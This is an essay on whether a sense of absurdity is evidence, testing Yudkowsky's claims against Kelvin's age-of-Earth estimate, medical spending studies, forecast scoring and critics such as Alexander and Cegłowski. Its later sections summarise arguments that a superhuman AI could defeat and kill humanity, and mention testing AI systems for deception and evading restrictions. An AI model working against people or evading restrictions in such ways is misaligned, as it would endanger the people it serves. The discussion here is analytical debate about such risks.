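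Geologists had generally inferred a much older Earth from the thickness of sediments and the slowness of erosion, and many of them shortened their estimates to fit Kelvin's. They let a precise calculation override cruder evidence that was closer to the truth. The engineer John Perry, a former assistant of Kelvin's, found the weak point in the calculation in 1895. If heat moves more easily through the deep interior than through the crust, the interior keeps supplying heat to the surface and the temperature gradient stays steep for much longer, perhaps billions of years. Perry's argument did not depend on radioactivity, which Henri Becquerel discovered the following year. Kelvin had written in 1862 that the Sun would fail within some millions of years "unless sources now unknown to us" existed, but he gave that exception less and less weight as he grew surer of his numbers.

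The designers of Castle Bravo made a narrower mistake. Their fuel contained two kinds of lithium, and they expected the more common kind, lithium-7, to contribute almost nothing. In the explosion, fast neutrons split it into helium, tritium and another neutron, and the extra tritium fed the fusion reaction. The yield was about twice the top of the predicted range, and a crew member of a Japanese fishing boat died after fallout reached the boat. Bravo is weaker evidence against the rule than the Kelvin example, because people who ignored the physics and went by surface impressions would have had no reason to predict fifteen megatons rather than five.

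Yudkowsky answers cases like these by separating an expert's confident opinion from a calculation made strictly from actuarial data or from a "precise, precisely confirmed model". His example of a trustworthy calculation is the odds of winning a lottery. If combinatorics could not correctly predict that a ticket has a one in a hundred million chance of winning, ticket sellers would go broke. But he admits that experts who calculate odds of a million to one must have been wrong more often than one time in a million.

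The proviso excludes Kelvin and Bravo if we apply it to the whole model and not just to the laws in it. Laboratory work had precisely confirmed the equation for heat conduction, but nobody had confirmed that the Earth is a uniform solid in which heat moves only by conduction. The Bravo designers knew a great deal of nuclear physics, but the United States had never exploded a bomb of this kind with solid lithium fuel. The helium balloon clearly meets the proviso, since people have checked the theory of buoyancy against floating and sinking objects for centuries.

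Suppose a model's estimate of the chance of an accident is one in a million, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the model has left something out, and in that case the chance of an accident is one in ten. The overall risk is then about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the model's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. Making the model's arithmetic more precise would barely change the overall estimate.

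So the proviso makes the rule defensible but less useful. People mostly cry "absurd" at things nobody has built yet, and a precisely confirmed model of the whole device rarely exists for those. Kelvin also believed he had such a model. The calculation should still usually count for more than the feeling, but "strictly override" is too strong for new technology.

### Does extra medical spending do nothing?

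Yudkowsky uses a medical example to illustrate how people can follow a surface rule over abstract evidence. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, he writes that studies show marginal spending on medicine has "zero net effect". "Marginal" means the last part of what a country spends, so the claim is compatible with antibiotics and surgery saving many lives. Hanson had been arguing for this claim on the same blog.

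The main evidence in 2007 was the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which ran from 1974 to 1982 and randomly assigned several thousand Americans to insurance plans. Some received free care, while others paid up to 95% of their bills, with a yearly cap. People on the least generous plan spent about 30% less than those with free care, yet the average participant was no less healthy by most measures. However, free care did improve eyesight and dental health, and lowered blood pressure among poor people whose blood pressure was high, by enough that the researchers expected fewer of them to die.

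A second large experiment came about almost by accident in 2008, when Oregon had too few places in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and held a lottery for them. After about two years, the winners used more care, were less often depressed and had far fewer ruinous bills. The researchers found no significant improvement in blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar. That agrees fairly well with what Yudkowsky had written, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a useful medical benefit.

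Neither experiment was large enough to detect a modest effect on deaths, but later studies were, and they found one. Jacob Goldin, Ithai Lurie and Janet McCubbin (2021), in *Health Insurance and Mortality*, used letters that the US tax authority had sent to a random selection of millions of households that had paid a penalty for lacking insurance. The letters led some people to get covered, and among people aged 45 to 64 there was about one fewer death for every 1,650 whose household received a letter. Angela Wyse and Bruce Meyer (2025), in *Saved by Medicaid*, followed tens of millions of low-income adults as states expanded Medicaid at different times. They estimated that expansion cut deaths in the group by 2.5% and saved about 27,000 lives between 2010 and 2022.

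These studies measure the effect of giving insurance to uninsured people, which may differ from the effect of spending more on people who are already well covered. The latter may still be close to zero, and RAND remains the best experiment on it. But the evidence never supported a claim as strong as "zero net effect". An experiment on a few thousand people can miss a real benefit, particularly when deaths are rare and the benefit goes mainly to the poor and the sick.

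This makes it an awkward example of absurdity misleading people. Suppose somebody read the claim in 2007, thought "but medicine cures people" and attributed the studies' results to small samples. That reader would have been relying on a surface rule, but would have been at least partly right. To call the reader biased, Yudkowsky had to assume that the abstract evidence was good enough to override the impression, and it probably wasn't.

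### Machines thinking

In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky listed "machines thinking" alongside an egg that unscrambles itself. Nineteen years later, eggs still don't unscramble themselves, but Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, has used the company's AI system Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof on 20 November 2026, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The day after its release, following several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

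Anyone who would have said in 2007 that a machine could not contribute to such a proof, because machines don't think, was wrong. That holds even if one declines to call what the machine did thinking, as some philosophers do on the ground that thought requires experience or understanding. This is Yudkowsky's best case. The egg and the machine felt similarly absurd, but physics all but rules out only the egg, so it was a better guide than the sense of absurdity.

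Alan Turing, however, had not shared the feeling. In 1950 he predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". His forecast was too early, but he based it on reasoning about what computers can do in principle, much as Yudkowsky recommends.

Freedom from the sense of absurdity also did not make Yudkowsky good at forecasting dates. He recalls in his chapter that he was once 90% sure artificial intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2025, and thought 2018 was the most likely year. By 2008 this seemed to him "like complete gibberish", and he could no longer say where he had got the numbers. Whether the forecast came true depends on what he meant by artificial intelligence. In July 2025, within his range, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but they were still plainly worse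 than people at many ordinary jobs. He withdrew the forecast because he had no model that could produce such a narrow range of dates, which would have been true even if a machine that everyone agreed was intelligent had appeared in 2018.

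## Is absurdity no evidence at all? What critics have answered

Single cases can show that a sense of absurdity sometimes misleads, but Yudkowsky made two much stronger claims. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, he called the heuristic's record "worse than maximum entropy", meaning worse than saying "I don't know". In a comment under *Stranger Than History*, he wrote that "surface absurdity counts for nothing" when one evaluates a possible future event.

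The comment implies that learning how absurd a claim sounds should not change its probability at all. The post is about how well people did when they dismissed claims as absurd. The post could be right even if the comment is wrong, because people can rely so heavily on weak evidence that they do worse than someone who admits to knowing nothing.

### The absurd claims that came to nothing

One reader of the post was sure that Yudkowsky was right about things that looked absurd a hundred years ago and had since happened, but called them "a highly self-selected sample". The reader thought a sense of absurdity would have done a fair bit better than maximum entropy across all the predictions people made in 1900. Another commenter recalled Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown.

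The objection is correct. To judge absurdity as evidence, we need to know how often claims that come true seem absurd beforehand, and how often claims that don't come true do. Yudkowsky's examples cover only claims that came true. Suppose 60% of the claims that came true had seemed absurd beforehand, as had 95% of those that didn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. A claim with a probability of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying those odds by 0.63 lowers the probability to about 6.6%.

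These figures are invented, but they show that most of what happens could look absurd in advance while absurdity still counted slightly against a claim. For absurdity to count much more strongly, lowering the same claim from 10% to 1%, it would have to be eleven times as common among false claims as among true ones, so at most 9% of the things that happened could have looked absurd.

Yudkowsky's comment would be literally true only if absurdity were equally common among true and false claims, which is possible. One LessWrong reader defended the heuristic by arguing that almost every possible absurd claim is false, and another answered that almost every possible ordinary claim is false too. Most forecasts that fail are ordinary ones about elections and prices. Whether absurdity is evidence depends on the mix of claims a person actually meets, and nobody in these discussions had counted those.

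A fair count would need forecasts written down before the outcome was known. The reader who raised the selection objection remembered a list from 1900 on which perhaps half the predictions had come true or nearly so. This was probably John Elfreth Watkins's article in the *Ladies' Home Journal* that December, in which he warned that the prophecies would seem strange, almost impossible. Watkins predicted that people would send colour photographs over any distance and that a man in the middle of the Atlantic would telephone his wife in Chicago, but also that mosquitoes would be gone and the letters C, X and Q would drop out of everyday use. The list suggests that strange forecasts are sometimes right, but Watkins collected them from experts, so they are little evidence about strange claims in general.

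### What it costs to call something absurd

Another commenter defended Yudkowsky on the grounds of forecasting accuracy. Suppose "absurd" means a probability of 1%, which the commenter thought was higher than most people would intend, and a tenth of the claims a person calls absurd come true. Each claim that comes true lowers the person's accuracy by a factor of ten compared with having said 10%, and the commenter argued that the nine correct dismissals for each such claim do not make up for it.

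We can check this with the logarithmic penalty, a standard way to score forecasts. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so a lower score is better and confident errors are very expensive. At 1% per claim, the average penalty is

0.1 × (−ln 0.01) + 0.9 × (−ln 0.99) ≈ 0.47.

| Probability given to each claim | Average penalty if one claim in ten comes true | Share that must come true before 50% would have been better |
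|---|---|---|
| 50% ("I don't know") | 0.69 | – |
| 10% (calibrated) | 0.33 | 27% |
| 1% | 0.47 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.69 | 10% |
| One in a million | 1.38 | 5% |

The commenter was right that saying "absurd" does worse than saying 10%. But Yudkowsky had compared it with saying "I don't know", which means 50% on a yes-or-no question. Calling the claims absurd still does better than that unless more than about 15% of them come true. If one of ten claims comes true, the person who calls them all absurd assigns the actual results about nine times the probability that someone who says 50% each time does.

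The result changes if "absurd" means a lower probability. At one in a thousand, "absurd" and "I don't know" score about the same, and at one in a million, "I don't know" scores far better. Someone who says "impossible" and means zero probability gets an infinite penalty the first time such a claim comes true. Yudkowsky described people who "ruled out" what later happened. If he meant that they gave it zero probability, his claim about their record is correct, but it would be much harder to establish for people who only thought such things very unlikely.

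The reader who had raised the selection objection later distinguished two meanings of "absurd". Calling a claim absurd can mean that it lacks surface plausibility, or that its probability is below 1% or 0.1%. The reader still thought that surface implausibility was some evidence, but agreed "completely" that it could never by itself justify assigning such a low probability to a prediction about the distant future. That conclusion seems right, and although it contradicts Yudkowsky's comment, it keeps most of what he wanted from the post.

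### How much "I don't know" rules out

Maximum entropy gives each answer a probability of 50% only when there are two possible answers. Entropy measures how evenly someone has spread their probabilities. For n mutually exclusive outcomes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and it is greatest when each outcome has probability 1/n. With a thousand outcomes, a person who claims no knowledge gives each of them 0.1%. Someone who calls one of those outcomes absurd, and means that it has a 1% chance, gives it ten times that probability.

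Yudkowsky used this himself in a December 2008 post, *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*. A man interviewed about a new Australian lottery put his chance of winning at fifty-fifty, because he would either win or not. He had divided his probability between two descriptions when he should have divided it among millions of combinations of balls. Yudkowsky calls "You won't win the lottery" an antiprediction. Anyone who claims no knowledge of the draw should make it, even though it can sound like a bold forecast.

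Other antipredictions are more debatable. Yudkowsky says that aliens won't have a sense of humour, because only a tiny fraction of possible minds have one. A commenter answered that useful traits tend to evolve more than once, so humans probably have a good portion of the common ones. They disagreed about which possibilities to treat as equally likely, which an appeal to ignorance cannot settle.

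Yudkowsky's example about AI shows how much depends on the way we spread probability over time. The idea that an AI might go from below human ability to above it in less than a week sounds absurd. Yudkowsky points out that a week is nothing special on an exponential scale that runs from the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, to the age of the universe. If we spread probability evenly over that scale, anything under a week gets about 80%, and the range from a week to a century gets 6%. If we instead give equal probability to equal lengths of time, anything under a week gets less than one chance in 700 billion. Yudkowsky admits that his version is "pretty naive" and uses it only to show that a forecast close to maximum entropy can sound startling.

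The claim that the absurdity heuristic did "worse than maximum entropy" is hard to assess as a claim about history. A century could go so many ways that an even spread of probability over all of them would also give a minuscule probability to what actually happened. Comparing the heuristic with ignorance requires a defined set of possible outcomes, which the 2007 post doesn't give.

### Every argument stops somewhere

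Scott Alexander wrote *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* after a reader criticized him for making fun of Neom, a Saudi project that included a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and about as long as Ireland. His main argument had been that the project was absurd. The reader thought someone who takes other strange-sounding ideas seriously should be more careful.

Alexander replied that every argument eventually rests on a judgement of absurdity. Suppose he calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget. This would prove nothing if the Saudis could build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. He could use their past projects to show that they can't, but then he would be assuming that they had not secretly developed amazing construction technology. He could look for evidence against that, but that evidence would rest on further assumptions.

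He thinks a writer can reasonably stop at the first assumption readers accept, and his readers already agreed that Neom was a bad idea. But laughing at an idea doesn't help when people disagree about it. As a young man he read a book of supposed studies of extrasensory perception and looked for rebuttals. He wanted arguments, but found only sceptics who called it absurd.

Someone thinking alone has no audience whose agreement can decide where to stop. A person who questions no assumptions is closed-minded, and a person who questions all of them never finishes. Alexander calls his answer "mediocre" and offers four partial remedies:

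1. Make predictions and check how often you are right. If things you give a 1% chance happen a third of the time, you are stopping too soon.
2. Let people you trust challenge you, and reconsider when they bring you facts. Alexander dislikes leaving the work to others, but thinks anyone who manages this does better than almost everybody.
3. Now and then, investigate something thoroughly even though you are sure about it. If many people do this, some of them will catch a false certainty by chance.
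4. Ask why you are considering the idea at all. You can dismiss a guess that a random number up to a million will be 282,058, because nothing suggested it. But the Saudi government had said that Neom was possible, so a sceptic has to explain why it would spend $500 billion on something absurd. Alexander's explanation was a megalomaniac king whom people are afraid to contradict.

The first remedy is the most useful, but it works only when people can learn the outcomes of their forecasts. Under the logarithmic penalty, someone who assigns a 1% chance to events that happen a third of the time scores 1.54, more than twice as badly as someone who always says 50%. They can discover this within a year if they forecast elections or construction budgets, but not if they make forecasts for 2076. The last remedy is risky, as Alexander admits, because people may use it to explain away an opponent's belief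 without showing that the belief is false.

Alexander's argument about assumptions proves that everyone must stop questioning somewhere, but not that the first reaction is as good a place to stop as any. The assumption that Saudi Arabia has no secret construction technology is much safer than the impression that a building looks silly, and it took only two steps to reach. How far to keep questioning should depend on how serious a mistake would be, so anyone asked to invest in Neom should have examined it far more closely than a blogger needed to. By 2024 the planners reportedly expected to finish only 2.4 of the skyscraper's 170 kilometres by 2030, so Alexander's quick judgement looks good so far.

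### When a strange argument seems convincing

Thirteen years earlier, in *Talking Snakes* (2009), Alexander described someone else making the judgement badly. He admitted some sympathy for the comedian Bill Maher's argument that Christians are adults who believe in a talking snake. Then a woman in a Cairo café told him that evolution meant believing that monkeys turn into humans, and that no book could persuade her of it. He could not see how her dismissal differed from his own. A commenter on the essay added that Christians and atheists really disagree about whether there is a God who works miracles. If there is, a talking snake is a small addition, so laughing at the snake avoids that question.

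Anna Salamon (2020), in *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, worries about what happens to people who learn to suppress their sense of absurdity. She co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning, and one problem she worked on was how to avoid dismissing ideas just because they seem absurd. Some of this work teaches people to predict the world better, but it can also train part of the mind to hide information from the rest. She came to think that her own efforts had sometimes weakened defences people needed. Someone who has just accepted that AI may transform the world can lose their common sense about everyday life.

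The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made a related argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He gave it as a talk in Zagreb in October 2016 and published the text on his site, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). People still recommend it, as Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) did this June.

Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine visitors in robes who say a UFO will arrive in two years. You talk with them for an hour and find their case irrefutable. If you take what he calls the inside view, you judge the arguments on their merits and join them. If you take the outside view, you notice they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and you conclude they are a cult. Cegłowski favours the outside view partly because he knows he is "an incredibly persuadable person". He used to drive home at night listening to conspiracy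 theorists on the radio, and sometimes pulled over under a streetlight, convinced a UFO was about to abduct him.

Cegłowski doesn't rely on appearances alone, since he spends half the talk on arguments about how intelligence works. He also opens with a strange idea that deserved a calculation, which was that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists at Los Alamos worked out in 1945 that it would not. Cegłowski thinks they could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, whereas AI risk was "completely inaccessible to experiment" with the technology of 2016. That is no longer true, since companies and independent evaluators now routinely test AI systems for deception and for evading restrictions.

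Matthew Gray replied for Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). Gray accepts that people should lower their estimate when an idea looks weird or crankish, which gives appearances more weight than Yudkowsky's "counts for nothing" does. But Gray thinks a good argument "screens off" the appearance, meaning that once you have heard and judged the reasons, you learn little more from how the speaker looked. Medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and to tell them apart you have to look at the arguments and the results.

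Whether this works depends on how well the listener can judge arguments. If one in a thousand claims as strange as the visitors' is true, and you are persuaded by nine in ten of the true ones and three in ten of the false ones, then being persuaded should raise your estimate only from 0.1% to 0.3%. If you know the subject so well that only one in a thousand false claims persuades you, your estimate should rise to 47%. Cegłowski's advice is therefore sound for a listener who is easily persuaded, while an expert can follow Gray's. Someone who can't tell which they are has good reason to start with Alexander's first remedy.

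Gray also objects that people can use the outside view against true ideas as easily as false ones. If the plant scientist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, a sceptic could have answered that almost nobody in history could credibly say so, which is the same answer the sceptic would give a crank. According to Gray, a good objection works better against false claims than true ones, as when someone shows that a piece of arithmetic implies 0 = 1.

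This point is again about the likelihood ratio, by which "it sounds absurd" is a poor objection but probably not a worthless one. A sceptic who had rejected everyone promising to save a billion lives would have been wrong about Borlaug and right about nearly all the others. Gray accepts such a record when experiments are cheap and people can try the idea anyway, but calls missing every "first" a fatal flaw when they can't.

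### The reception of the 2025 book

Yudkowsky met the same reaction when he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book argues that anyone who builds a superhuman AI with methods like today's will cause human extinction. Steven Levy, who interviewed both men for *Wired*, wrote that his gut feeling was that their scenarios were too bizarre to be true, but that he couldn't be sure they were wrong. Levy reasonably let the feeling lower his estimate of how likely the scenarios were without treating it as a refutation.

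The computer scientist Cal Newport was sceptical of Yudkowsky's warnings, but some of his readers questioned how much his doubts proved. One reader, replying to Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, agreed that language models would not lead to superintelligence and that it was more than five years away, but strongly denied that this was a reason not to talk about it. In another reply, a reader criticized people who conclude that superintelligence is impossible if language models cannot reach it, since researchers could try a different approach.

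Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate the complaint that their book's scenario is bizarre. They tell one detailed story of how an AI might kill everyone, and say that real events would go differently. They compare this to playing a much stronger chess program, where you can be confident of losing without knowing what moves it will make. They also argue that a superior opponent's methods would look impossible in advance, just as a stick that kills at a distance would have seemed impossible to an Aztec who had never heard of guns.

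The chess comparison is a good answer to anyone who rejects the conclusion because the story is far-fetched, since the conclusion doesn't depend on the story's details. But the comparison assumes that the AI would be far more capable than people and would be working against them. Pointing out how strange guns were to the Aztecs doesn't answer a critic who doubts either assumption.
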